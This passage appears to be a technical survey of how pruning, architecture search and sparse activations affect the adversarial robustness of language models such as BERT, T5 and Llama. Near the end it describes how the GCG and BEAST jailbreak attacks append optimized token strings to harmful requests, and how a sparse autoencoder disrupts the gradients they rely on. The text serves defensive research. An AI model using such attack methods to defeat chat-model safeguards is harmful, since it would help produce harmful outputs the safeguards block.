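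$$\varepsilon_m=\frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}},\qquad \delta_m=-\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m}.$$

The method removes the weight with the smallest $\varepsilon_m$, adds $\delta_m$ to the row and repeats. Both formulas are exact for a single removal, but choosing the best weight to remove at each step may not produce the best mask overall.

Take a row with weights (1, 2) and two calibration tokens, whose inputs are (3, 1) and (1, 1). The dense outputs are 5 and 3, and

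$$H=\begin{pmatrix}10&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\-1&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Weight removed | Error with no correction | Other weight after correction | Outputs after correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.8 | 5.4 and 1.8 | 1.6 |

Magnitude pruning would remove the weight of 1. The second-order rule removes the larger weight, because its input is small and the other input can partly replace it. Correcting the remaining weight matters more here than choosing which one to remove, because the correction cuts the error by four-fifths in either case.

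### A robust start and a moving input

Li and colleagues add a step before this procedure and make one change within it. They aim to preserve the pre-trained knowledge that they hypothesize robustness depends on.

The first step is to make the dense model robust, so that later failures are more likely to come from the pruning. The researchers fine-tune BERT ten times with different optimizers, learning rates, random seeds and lengths of training, using adversarial training in five of the runs. They then rank the models by accuracy under attack and average their weights greedily, starting with the best model and adding each of the others only if the averaged model performs no worse. The result is a single model of the original size.

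The change within the procedure deals with errors that build up from layer to layer. Once the first layer is sparse, the second receives altered inputs $\widehat X$, so both its Hessian and its original weights are out of date. Li and colleagues keep the dense model's output $Y$ as the target and refit the weights to reach it from the inputs that the layer will actually receive:

$$\overline W=Y\widehat X^{\top}\big(\widehat X\widehat X^{\top}\big)^{-1}.$$

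They then prune $\overline W$ with a Hessian computed from $\widehat X$. For example, a single weight of 2 and an input of 3 give a target of 6. If earlier pruning lowers the input to 2.5, the old weight gives 5, but a refitted weight of 2.4 gives 6 again. With many tokens, the refitted weights are the best compromise across all of them. They also refit BERT's final layers but leave them dense.

Work on larger models supports the concern about accumulating errors. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) proves that a larger reconstruction error in one layer raises the lower bound on the error in the next. *Týr-the-Pruner* (2025) removes whole structures from Llama-3.1-8B. At 50% sparsity, perplexity was 538 when each layer was pruned without accounting for earlier pruning, and 66 when the method accounted for an average of the possible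 earlier errors.

### Results on BERT

The "attacked" columns in the table show accuracy under TextFooler. The sparsity percentages exclude the embeddings, so 50% sparsity removes about 39% of the whole model and 87.5% removes about 68%.

| Model | SST-2 clean | SST-2 attacked | AG News clean | AG News attacked | IMDB clean | IMDB attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary fine-tuning | 92.3 | 12.7 | 94.7 | 19.1 | 95.1 | 7.4 |
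| Dense, FreeLB | 91.5 | 28.3 | 94.8 | 37.8 | 94.3 | 36.2 |
| Dense, averaged | 91.4 | 30.4 | 94.4 | 48.5 | 95.2 | 44.4 |
| Layer copying, 30% | 90.2 | 42.3 | 93.8 | 48.6 | 94.6 | 57.3 |
| Robust ticket, 30% | 90.8 | 28.9 | 94.9 | 33.4 | 92.1 | 55.7 |
| Layer copying, 50% | 88.3 | 43.1 | 93.4 | 48.5 | 94.2 | 53.2 |
| Robust ticket, 50% | 90.5 | 24.8 | 94.8 | 28.8 | 93.2 | 31.5 |
| Layer copying, 87.5% | 85.6 | 37.6 | 92.4 | 41.3 | 91.6 | 35.6 |
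| Robust ticket, 87.5% | 85.2 | 7.8 | 91.8 | 8.3 | 89.2 | 6.5 |

At 50% sparsity on SST-2, pruning raised accuracy under attack by 12.7 points over the averaged dense model and lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points. On IMDB, it raised accuracy under attack by 8.8 points, or 44 of the 500 test reviews, and lowered clean accuracy by 1 point. On AG News, it did not improve accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by 1 point.

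Much of the robustness came from averaging, before any pruning. On SST-2, the 50% sparse model's accuracy under attack was 30.4 points higher than ordinary BERT's, and averaging alone accounts for 17.7 of those points. Averaging also accounts for 37 of the 45.8 points gained on IMDB and for the whole gain on AG News. The comparison with robust tickets is uneven because the tickets started from BERT's pre-trained weights, without this averaging. Even so, they nearly matched layer copying on IMDB at 30% sparsity. Layer copying has its clearest advantage at 87.5% sparsity, where the tickets lost almost all their robustness.

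Li and colleagues present their method as needing no retraining, but this is true only of the pruning. The ten fine-tuning runs total 173 epochs, and each resulting model must be tested against an attack before the averaging can begin. This takes much longer than one search for a robust ticket.

With BERT-large at 50% sparsity, accuracy under attack also rose on SST-2, from 36.4% to 47.1%, and on IMDB, from 48.4% to 55.8%, but fell on AG News, from 56.5% to 53.5%. Under BERT-Attack and TextBugger, the pruned BERT-base beat both robust tickets and EarlyRobust on all three datasets. But Li and colleagues give no scores for the averaged dense model under these two attacks, so it is unclear whether pruning helped there.

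They also tried a more regular pattern that keeps 32 of every 64 neighbouring weights. On SST-2, it did about as well as unstructured pruning, with 88.4% clean accuracy and 44.3% under attack. EarlyRobust scored 15.6% under attack at the same sparsity, but it removes whole heads and neurons, which is a much harsher constraint, and its designers recommend removing less than half the network.

### Why a copy can be more robust than the original

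A perfect copy of the averaged model would also score 30.4% on SST-2, so the sparse model's extra 12.7 points must come from how it differs from the model it copies. Li and colleagues believe that sparsity acts as regularization, but they did not test this.

The two-weight row shows one way an imperfect copy could be more robust than the original. Suppose the row is a linear classifier whose correct answer is +1 on both tokens, and an attacker can shift each input by 1. The attack lowers each of the dense row's margins by 3, the sum of its weights, leaving 2 and 0. After the rule removes the second weight and corrects the first, the attack lowers each margin by only 1.8, leaving 3.6 and 0. Removing the other weight would have left 0 and 0, so the result depends on which weight is removed.

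In a real layer, the reconstruction error is measured only on ordinary sentences. Pruning can change how the layer responds to patterns that are rare in those sentences with little effect on this error, and word substitutions may produce such patterns. If pruning weakens the response, the model becomes harder to mislead, but the objective does not require this. That could explain why the gain in robustness varies so much between datasets.

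The evidence in the paper mostly concerns how closely the sparse model copies the dense one. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the two models' representations of a sentence at each layer. In the last layer, it was 0.22 for their method and 0.69 for magnitude pruning with FreeLB. After an attack on the sentence, the distances were 0.03 and 0.69. But they chose attacked sentences that their method classified correctly and other methods did not, and in the example they illustrate, the dense model was also right. Such cases show that robustness survived the pruning. To explain why it increased, researchers would need to examine sentences on which the sparse model resists the attack and the dense one fails. SST-2 must have at least 110 of these among its 872 test sentences.

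Another experiment started from the same averaged model but used iterative magnitude pruning instead. At 50% sparsity, accuracy under attack on SST-2 was only 4.8%, or 7.9% with FreeLB added, both lower than for ordinary dense BERT. But these alternatives retrain the network, so the experiment changes both the rule for removing weights and what happens to the remaining weights afterwards. Retraining on the task may have undone the gains from averaging. No experiment prunes an ordinary BERT by layer copying or leaves out the refitting step, so the contribution of each part is unknown.

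With more calibration sentences from SST-2, both clean accuracy and robustness rose until they levelled off. (The main experiments used between 256 and 1,024 sentences.) This suggests that the robustness gain did not come from inaccurate copying, because better calibration should then have lowered the sparse model's robustness towards the dense model's.

As in other pruning experiments, robustness on SST-2 rose and then fell as sparsity increased. It was 42.3% at 30% sparsity, 43.1% at 50%, 40.2% at 75% and 37.6% at 87.5%, while clean accuracy fell steadily from 90.2% to 85.6%. At 87.5% sparsity, the pruned model was still more robust than the averaged dense model on SST-2, but less robust on AG News and IMDB.

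Pruning without retraining may also distort the confidence scores that guide TextFooler, as rounding may have done in the quantization experiment. Testing each model on the sentences that fooled the other would help distinguish this distortion from real robustness.

### One-shot pruning of billion-weight models

Li and colleagues doubted that their method would work for models with billions of weights, because of the computation needed for the Hessian and its inverse. They estimated that a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs needs on the order of $d_{\text{in}}^3\,d_{\text{out}}$ operations, so doubling a model's width multiplies the computation for each layer by 16. The computation is this large because each row of the weight matrix loses different weights and then needs its own inverse Hessian.

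Frantar and Alistarh had found a way around this earlier in 2023. Their method, SparseGPT, works through the columns of a weight matrix from left to right. When it removes a weight, it corrects only the weights further right in the same row. All the rows therefore need the same inverse Hessian at each column, and a quick update turns it into the one for the next column. Each correction adjusts fewer weights, so the copy is somewhat worse, but the computation grows only with the cube of the width. To decide which weights to remove, SparseGPT compares the errors $\varepsilon_m$ within blocks of 128 columns, so it can remove more weights from some columns than from others.

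SparseGPT pruned OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, in about four hours on one graphics processor, using 128 passages of web text as calibration data. At 50% sparsity, the model's perplexity improved slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21, whereas magnitude pruning raised it to about 43,000. SparseGPT's results were worse on smaller models, and the perplexity of the 125-million-weight version rose from 27.7 to 36.9.

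Wanda, the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, drops the correction altogether. It scores each weight by

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

its size times the overall size of its input on the calibration data, and removes the lowest scores in each row. The square of this score is the error from removing one weight and correcting nothing, which was 10 and 8 in the two-weight example. It equals SparseGPT's score if the inputs are uncorrelated. Wanda needs no matrix inverse, and computing its scores can be 300 times as fast.

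Input size matters so much because models with more than about 6 billion weights have a few features roughly 100 times as large as the rest. A small weight applied to one of these features can be essential, but magnitude pruning removes it. The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks for Llama models at 50% sparsity.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 60.0 | 62.6 | 65.4 | 67.0 |
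| Magnitude | 46.9 | 47.6 | 53.8 | 62.7 |
| SparseGPT | 54.9 | 58.6 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Wanda | 54.2 | 59.3 | 63.6 | 66.7 |

A pruned model can copy the dense model more closely and still perform worse. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) took a 7-billion-weight Llama model pruned with Wanda and retuned its surviving weights to match the dense model more closely. Matching whole transformer blocks, each fed with the dense model's activations, cut the final error from 3.56 to 0.51 and average perplexity from 9.77 to 8.83. Matching overlapping pairs of blocks cut the error further, to 0.38, but perplexity rose to 9.18 because the model had overfitted the calibration text. Adding text generated by the dense model reduced this overfitting. The choice of calibration text may matter even more for a robustness-aware version, since attacked inputs differ from ordinary ones by design.

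### Robustness-aware versions for large models

SparseGPT and Wanda made layer copying practical for models with billions of weights, but their papers report only perplexity and ordinary accuracy. No one seems to have tested the complete method of Li and colleagues on a model that large yet, although several later studies come close to testing parts of it.

Pruning methods for large models also use this error correction to preserve accuracy. *A Convex-optimization-based Layer-wise Post-training Pruner for Large Language Models* (2024) compares the dense output with the output of each pruned operation, run on inputs that earlier pruning has altered. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) describes D²Prune, a 2026 method that allows for differences between calibration activations and those the model meets later. An attack also creates such a difference, but does so deliberately to cause harm.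 *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) tests pruned Llama models on ANLI, a fixed set of adversarial reasoning examples, but it measures robustness only after pruning and doesn't use it to choose what to remove.

Si and colleagues use Wanda's score to find "unsafe tickets" in chat models, but compute it only over the tokens of the model's answer. Unlike reconstruction, their method aims to make the pruned model stop copying the dense one on harmful requests. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, also improve resistance to jailbreaks by removing neurons, but during further training.

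The refitting step should be practical in a direct test because it takes one matrix inverse per layer, which SparseGPT already computes. SparseGPT's column order could also replace the slow row-by-row removal. Averaging would take more compute, since it requires several fine-tuned copies of a large model and an attack on each. Researchers could start without averaging by pruning a single adversarially trained chat model, with and without refitting, and attacking it before and after pruning.

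## Searching for architectures that resist attack

Pruning starts from an existing design, usually BERT's, and only removes parts. In architecture search, a program chooses the design, including the types of layers, their widths and the connections between them. Structured pruning, as in EarlyRobust, is a narrow form of search in which every candidate is part of one trained model. If a network's design affects how easily an attacker can mislead it, a wider search could aim for a small, robust design from the start.

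### Space, strategy and score

An architecture search needs a search space (the set of networks it may build), a strategy for choosing which network to try next, and a way to score each one. In *AdaBERT*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for small networks that could replace BERT on a single task. Each network in their search space stacks up to eight copies of a cell, a small graph in which each connection applies an operation. The operation can be a convolution, which mixes a token's vector with those of its neighbours, or pooling, which takes the neighbours' average or maximum. It can also copy its input unchanged or remove the connection (the "zero" operation).

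The strategy is gradient descent on the probability of each choice, with a smooth approximation much like the one behind hard concrete gates. The score to minimize is

$$L = 0.2\,L_{\text{labels}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{distil}} + 4\,L_{\text{size}},$$

where $L_{\text{labels}}$ measures errors on the task, $L_{\text{distil}}$ measures disagreement with BERT's predictions, and $L_{\text{size}}$ grows with the number of weights and the amount of arithmetic.

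For the film-review sentences of SST-2, the search produced a three-layer network with 6.4 million weights. This network ran 29 times as fast as BERT and scored 91.8%, compared with BERT's 93.3%. For MNLI, a harder task, the search produced a seven-layer network. The designs did not carry over from one task to another. When Chen and colleagues trained the SST-2 design on MNLI, it scored 64.0%, below both the 81.3% of the MNLI design and the 69.7% average of random designs. They did not include robustness in the score used for the search.

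### Where sparsity enters

The size term in AdaBERT's score favours networks with few weights. A network can also be sparse because its graph has few connections, even if its layers are large. One way to find such a graph is to train a supernet, a large network that contains every candidate, with a penalty that reduces the number of connections.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Architecture Search as Sparse Supernet*, built a method of this kind called SparseNAS. Each node $j$ of the supernet adds up every possible operation $o$ on every earlier node $i$, scaled by a factor $A$:

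$$x_j=\sum_{i<j}\sum_{o}A^{o}_{ij}\,o(x_i).$$

To the ordinary loss they add the penalty

$$\lambda\alpha\sum|A|\;+\;\lambda(1-\alpha)\sum_n\sqrt{k_n}\,\lVert A_{(n)}\rVert_2,$$

where $A_{(n)}$ lists the $k_n$ factors on connections into node $n$. The sum of absolute values removes single operations, while the other sum removes whole nodes. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves every factor towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, and then shrinks each node's list as a whole.

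Suppose three operations lead into a node with factors 0.5, −0.2 and 0.05, and both parts of the penalty have a step size of 0.1. The first adjustment changes the factors to 0.4, −0.1 and 0, which removes the third operation. The vector of factors now has length 0.41. The second adjustment shortens it by $0.1\sqrt3\approx0.17$, which leaves 0.23, −0.06 and 0. If the factors were 0.15, −0.12 and 0.05 instead, the vector would have length 0.05 after the first adjustment. This is less than 0.17, so the second adjustment would remove the whole node.

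Wu and colleagues tested a recurrent language model, an older design that reads one word at a time, on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank. Its perplexity was 55.37, compared with 55.70 for a model found by DARTS, an earlier search method, and 58.80 for a hand-designed model. The two models found by search had 23 million weights each, so the sparser graph did not reduce the number of weights. On small images, the SparseNAS network had 4.2 million weights, compared with 3.3 million for the DARTS network. Wu and colleagues did not attack any of these models, so their experiments do not show whether thinning the graph affects robustness.

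### RoSearch

In *RoSearch*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021) made an attack part of the architecture search. (This is a different team from the Guo and colleagues who pruned image classifiers.) They first showed that small models distilled from BERT were more fragile than BERT. On SST-2, TextFooler cut accuracy to 12.4% for BERT, 7.1% for their version of AdaBERT, and 6.2% for PKD, a six-layer distilled BERT. The attack also had to change fewer words to mislead AdaBERT (14%) than BERT (19%).

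The search copies natural selection:

1. Apply random mutations to the simplest network in the search space until there are 100 networks.
2. Train each new network by distillation from a BERT fine-tuned on the task.
3. Attack it with TextFooler and compute its fitness.
4. Pick two networks at random, discard the less fit one and add a mutated copy of the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until fitness stops improving.

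Each network consists of an embedding table, three to eight copies of a block, and a classifier. The vectors passed between blocks have 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A block is a graph with an input, an output and up to four layers between them. Each layer can be an ordinary convolution, a separable convolution (which has fewer weights), an attention layer or a gated linear unit, which multiplies its signal by a learned gate. The search also chooses each layer's width, its activation function, how it combines its inputs, and its kernel size or number of heads. Connections can only run forwards, so a block can have at most 15. Multiplying these choices gives about $6\times10^{16}$ designs, before excluding those whose graphs don't connect properly.

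A mutation changes the number of blocks, the width between them, one connection or one property of a layer. If the mutation leaves a layer without an input or output, the program adds a random connection.

Ordinary layer-by-layer distillation is awkward because candidates differ in depth and layout. Guo and colleagues therefore attach a small classifier, called a probe, to each layer of BERT and each block of the student. They train the student's probes to give the same predictions as BERT's, and the student to match BERT's final output. They train each candidate for 15 epochs, and the search used about 16 graphics processors.

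The fitness of a network $S$ is

$$F(S)=A_{\text{clean}}+A_{\text{attacked}}-2P,$$

where the two accuracies are percentages and $P$ is the number of weights in millions. The table gives the published results, with $F$ calculated from them. "Adversarial" marks models fine-tuned on altered sentences.

| Data and model | Clean (%) | Under TextFooler (%) | Weights (millions) | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
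| SST-2, BERT | 92.3 | 12.4 | 110 | −115.3 |
| SST-2, BERT, adversarial | 92.1 | 21.3 | 110 | −106.6 |
| SST-2, PKD | 90.7 | 6.2 | 67 | −37.1 |
| SST-2, PKD, adversarial | 83.7 | 14.0 | 67 | −36.3 |
| SST-2, AdaBERT | 89.0 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 83.3 |
| SST-2, AdaBERT, adversarial | 73.4 | 22.0 | 6.4 | 82.6 |
| SST-2, RoSearch | 84.1 | 45.8 | 24 | 81.9 |
| AG News, BERT | 95.0 | 27.0 | 110 | −98.0 |
| AG News, BERT, adversarial | 94.0 | 35.8 | 110 | −90.2 |
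| AG News, PKD | 94.8 | 18.7 | 67 | −20.5 |
| AG News, PKD, adversarial | 90.0 | 19.3 | 67 | −24.7 |
| AG News, RoSearch | 90.3 | 47.8 | 16.9 | 104.3 |

### What the robustness cost

The network found for SST-2 was 33.4 points more accurate than BERT under attack and had 78% fewer weights. The AG News network was 20.8 points more accurate under attack and had 85% fewer weights. On clean inputs, accuracy fell by 8.2 points on SST-2 and 4.7 on AG News. Guo and colleagues call this loss low, but it roughly doubles the error rate on both datasets. If only accuracy matters, the networks are better choices than BERT only when more than about 20% of inputs come from an attacker on SST-2, or about 18% on AG News.

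The search for robustness may not have caused all of this loss. During the search on SST-2, the candidates' clean accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% while their robustness gradually rose, so the search space and the short training may have limited accuracy. Running the same search without the attack term would show how much the search for robustness lowered clean accuracy, but the paper has no such control.

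Other methods offered similar trade-offs. The 87.5% sparse BERT from *Towards Robust Pruning* has about 35 million weights. The SST-2 network is smaller and scores 8 points higher on robustness, but 1.5 points lower on clean accuracy. The dense baselines in the two papers are almost identical. On AG News, the adversarially trained BERT in RoSearch is a weak baseline because it gained only 9 points under attack, far less than FreeLB++ had achieved.

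Two features of the experiment could make the selected networks look more robust than they are. The paper mentions no separate validation data, so the search may have selected networks on the same test sentences used for the final scores. The experiment also used TextFooler both to select the networks and to test them, which could favour networks with misleading confidence scores. Testing the selected networks on new sentences with BERT-Attack or TextBugger would address both concerns.

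### What the fitness score rewards

AdaBERT scores higher on the published fitness formula than the network that RoSearch reports for SST-2, even though AdaBERT gets only 7.1% of attacked sentences right. The RoSearch network gains 38.7 points under attack and loses 4.9 on clean text, for a net gain of 33.8. But it has 17.6 million more weights, for which the formula subtracts 35.2 points. The RoSearch network would rank higher if the formula multiplied $P$ by less than about 1.92 instead of 2.

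This does not prove that the search missed the best network available to it, because AdaBERT may lie outside the search space. AdaBERT uses pooling and dilated convolutions, which skip over some neighbouring tokens, and RoSearch offers neither as a layer.

However, the space does contain networks about as small. BERT's embedding table has about 24 million weights at a width of 768, so it would have about 4 million at a width of 128, and three simple blocks would add few more. A network with 5 million weights, 84% clean accuracy and 8% accuracy under attack would score 82, slightly above the reported winner, so the formula does not rule out such a fragile network.

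The published choice has at least two possible explanations. The search may have left the embedding table out of $P$, which would lower the penalty on a wide network far more than on AdaBERT. Or the researchers may have picked an especially robust network from several with similar scores, since they note that such networks differed in accuracy and robustness. In either case, the formula does not fully explain why this network was chosen. A developer could avoid the problem by setting a maximum size and a minimum clean accuracy, then searching for the most robust network within those limits.

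### Which layers and connections went with robustness

Guo and colleagues also looked for patterns among all the networks that their SST-2 search had trained.

| More of this in each block | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutions | Higher | Lower |
| Gated linear units | Higher | Lower |
| Separable convolutions | Higher | Higher, up to a moderate number |
| Attention layers | Lower | Higher, up to a moderate number |
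| Connections | Little effect, except lowest with the fewest | Higher from four, lower beyond eight |

Blocks that used more than three nodes of the graph were also more robust. Ordinary convolutions and gated linear units were associated with higher clean accuracy but lower robustness. Separable convolutions were the only type associated with both higher clean accuracy and higher robustness.

The pattern for connections resembles the rise and fall seen when pruning weights. The most robust blocks use roughly a quarter to a half of the 15 possible connections. But these are correlations. There are only four places for layers, so adding an attention layer usually means leaving out something else. The networks also descend from one another, so a feature can become common among the robust ones because a successful ancestor happened to have it. Swapping one layer at a time in otherwise identical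 networks would give better evidence.

### Why a robust teacher did not produce a robust student

Making BERT robust before a student learns from it, which seems easier than searching for a new architecture, did little for the student's robustness when Guo and colleagues tried it on SST-2 with the AdaBERT design. Adversarial fine-tuning raised the teacher's accuracy under attack from 12.4% to 21.3%, but the student's rose only from 7.1% to 7.3%, and its clean accuracy fell from 89.0% to 87.5%. When they also gave the students the altered sentences from the teacher's training, the student of the ordinary teacher scored 7.6% under attack, and the student of the robust teacher scored 7.9%.

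The loss in ordinary distillation compares the student model with its teacher only on the sentences in the training data, so the student learns little about how the teacher responds to small changes in them. The two models can agree on "Perfect performance by the actor" and still give different answers when "Spotless" replaces "Perfect".

The altered sentences supplied only some of this information, because they target the teacher's weaknesses and the student can have others. When Guo and colleagues tested AdaBERT on sentences that had fooled an ordinary BERT, it classified 53.7% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 7.1% under an attack aimed at AdaBERT itself.

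The student's small size is another likely obstacle. Adversarially fine-tuning the student itself raised its accuracy under attack to 22.0%, about the same as the robust teacher's, but lowered its clean accuracy to 73.4%. The larger teacher had lost only 0.2 points. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust networks need more capacity.

Guo and colleagues describe, but did not test, a robust distillation method for images that addresses the missing comparison by training the student to match, on an altered image, the teacher's answer on the original. A version for text would have to attack the student repeatedly during training. Results from Xu and colleagues' pruned and distilled BERT suggest that starting from the teacher's weights may also help.

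### Robust search in image models

Most earlier work on architecture and robustness concerned images. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared classifiers found by automated search with hand-designed ones, all without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a DARTS network found by search scored 97.0% on clean images and 7.1% under the PGD attack, while the hand-designed DenseNet-169 scored 94.7% and 26.2%. Under a weaker one-step attack, the DARTS network did better. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) covers attacks on all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard search space and reports a wide spread in robustness. Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, used reinforcement learning to train a program to shrink large image networks, rewarding it for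 compression and for accuracy under attack. Against strong attacks, the program shrank the last stage of the network most and largely spared the first two. The main obstacle to this research was computing time. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) covers the same 6,466 designs, each adversarially trained three times on each of three datasets. One round on one dataset took 34 hours on 350 graphics processors, so the whole benchmark took about 107,000 processor-hours.

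### Scoring networks without training them

A zero-cost proxy avoids most of this expense by estimating a network's quality without training it. *TRNAS* describes a proxy for the robustness of image networks. For language models, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroLM*, proposed a proxy that needs no data at all. It scores each weight matrix $W$ by

$$S(W)=\frac{1}{\min(n,m)}\sum_j\sigma_j^2=\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{\min(n,m)},$$

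where $\sigma_j$ are the matrix's stretching factors, and $n$ and $m$ are its height and width. This is the sum of its squared weights divided by its shorter side. The proxy adds up the scores for attention and feed-forward matrices separately, then combines them with a tuned balance between the two.

Chen and colleagues included adversarial examples in their tests but did not search for robust networks. They attacked a full BERT with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, another word-substitution attack. They ran the resulting sentences through 1,000 subnetworks of BERT and calculated how closely the proxy's ranking of the subnetworks matched the ranking by each measured result. In the table, 1 means the two rankings have the same order and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

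| Attack | SST-2, accuracy on altered text | SST-2, attack success rate | QNLI, accuracy on altered text | QNLI, attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| TextBugger | −0.53 | 0.89 | −0.37 | 0.66 |
| PWWS | −0.74 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

The proxy predicted clean accuracy on SST-2 well, with a correlation of 0.90. But subnetworks with higher scores tended to be more accurate on TextFooler's sentences and less accurate on those from the other two attacks, so the proxy can't reliably identify robust networks. Counting weights gave almost the same correlations on SST-2, at 0.44 for TextFooler and −0.52 and −0.74 for the other two attacks. High-scoring subnetworks also had higher attack success rates in every test.

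A likely reason is that these sentences were built to fool the full BERT. Larger subnetworks resemble BERT more and probably share more of its mistakes. The experiment therefore measures robustness to attacks transferred from BERT, which can differ greatly from robustness to direct attacks. Guo and colleagues found no correlation between the two among RoSearch's candidates, so they attacked every candidate directly.

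### Search on large language models

No published architecture search seems to score large language models by how well they resist attack. *Large Language Model Assisted Adversarial Robustness Neural Architecture Search* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to search for robust architectures for other networks.

Searches that redesign large models aim for accuracy and efficiency. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes Puzzle, a method that scores the quality of each alternative version of each layer. A solver then picks one version per layer, subject to limits on memory, delay and throughput. *TraceNAS* (2026) reports a search that cut Llama-2-7B to 2.7 billion weights. After retraining, the smaller model averaged 62.8% on eight ordinary benchmarks, 5.5 points better than a model with the same cuts in every layer. *Elastic Architecture Search for Efficient Language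 Models* (Wang, 2025) likewise searches for compact models that perform well on ordinary tasks. ZeroLM's proxy took 25 minutes to find a 5.4-billion-weight version of Llama that averaged 65.4% on commonsense tasks. A search that tested candidates on real data took 36 hours and reached 65.8%.

Applying RoSearch's procedure at this scale would take a lot of computation, because it trains and attacks every candidate. The TraceNAS comparison used 20 billion tokens to retrain each pruned model. Puzzle's approach might be easier to adapt, since researchers could add a measure of robustness to the score of each layer version and leave the solver unchanged. But the solver would have to predict a whole model's robustness from scores for separate layers, and an attack can exploit how layers interact, so researchers would still need to test the finished model against attacks.

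### Constraining the signs of weights

Architecture can also affect robustness without making a model sparse. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, redesigned the feed-forward blocks of T5-small, a 60-million-weight model that reads one text and writes another. They fix a set of directions in the space of a token's vector, each meant to stand for some aspect of meaning. If a block's input increases along some of these directions and decreases along none, its output cannot decrease along any of them. A block with this property is monotone. Its update is

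$$F(h)=h+A^{\dagger}g(Ah),$$

where $A$ converts the vector $h$ into coordinates along the chosen directions and $A^{\dagger}$ converts the result back. The small network $g$ has only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease. Each weight is calculated as $\log(1+e^{v})$, which is positive for any trainable number $v$. The constraint therefore sets no weights to zero. Attention remains unconstrained, so the model can still use it to handle negation and contrast.

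Cooper and colleagues fine-tuned the monotone model and an ordinary T5-small to summarize news, then attacked 100 articles with HotFlip, which uses gradients to find the five most influential tokens and choose replacements that raise the loss. An attack counted as successful if it raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Model | Attack success rate (%) | Average rise in loss | Summary quality (ROUGE-L) |
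|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained T5-small | 69 | 0.42 | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary | 63 | 0.35 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuned, monotone | 19 | 0.14 | 24.2 |

ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. The monotone model scored 0.8 points, or 3%, lower than the ordinary fine-tuned model. On a second news dataset, it scored 12.9 compared with 13.3. With only 200 articles in each test, the margins of error overlap. The pre-trained model scored higher than both fine-tuned models, and 2.4 points higher than the monotone one.

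Cooper and colleagues attribute the robustness to weaker gradients. A unit whose activation function levels off for large inputs passes back almost no gradient when its input is large. ReLU does not level off for large inputs, so the explanation depends on the activation function. Weaker gradients give HotFlip less information, but they do not mean that harmful replacements are rare. TextFooler, which needs no gradients, might still find them.

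The other attack in the study places one fixed string of tokens before every article. It raised the loss by less than 1% for all three models, too little to compare their robustness. Cooper and colleagues suggest that their approach could also help against jailbreaks, but they tested attacks only on a small summarizer.

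## Sparse activations and sparse routing

Pruning and architecture search produce a smaller network before any input arrives. A model can also keep all its weights and use only a few features or experts for each token. This could weaken an attack by discarding the small changes the attack makes inside the model. But the model has to select which parts to use, and an attacker may be able to change that selection.

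### A sparse autoencoder inside a chat model

Each layer of a transformer reads a token's vector and adds its own result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers usually train one to inspect what a model represents, and leave the model alone. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, put the autoencoder into the stream itself, so that all later layers receive its approximation $\hat h$ instead of the original vector $h$:

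$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

In Google's Gemma-2 9B, $h$ has 3,584 numbers and $z$ has about 16,000, nearly all of them zero. The chat model's weights don't change. Because the encoder sets weak features to zero, it might stop an attack that slightly raises many overlapping features to exploit superposition.

Two attacks tested this by adding a string of tokens to a harmful request. GCG uses gradients to choose the tokens. BEAST uses beam search, which extends the string one token at a time and keeps the most promising versions. For GCG, the gradient has to pass back through the autoencoder to reach the added tokens $x$:

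$$\nabla_x L=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat h}\,\frac{\partial\hat h}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x},\qquad \frac{\partial\hat h}{\partial h}=W_{\text{dec}}\,D\,W_{\text{enc}}.$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active feature and a 0 for each inactive one. If 11 features are active at a token, the gradient there can vary in at most 11 of 3,584 independent directions. It carries no information about features that are inactive at that token but would be active at another.

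Saiyed and colleagues argue that the defence does not rely on hiding gradients, since the attacker can compute them at every step. But those gradients can still be a poor guide for the attacker's search. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the attack's final loss was 31% higher with the autoencoder in place. The cosine similarity between successive gradients also rose from 0.50 to 0.80, which suggests that the search was stuck.

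### How much the attacks lost

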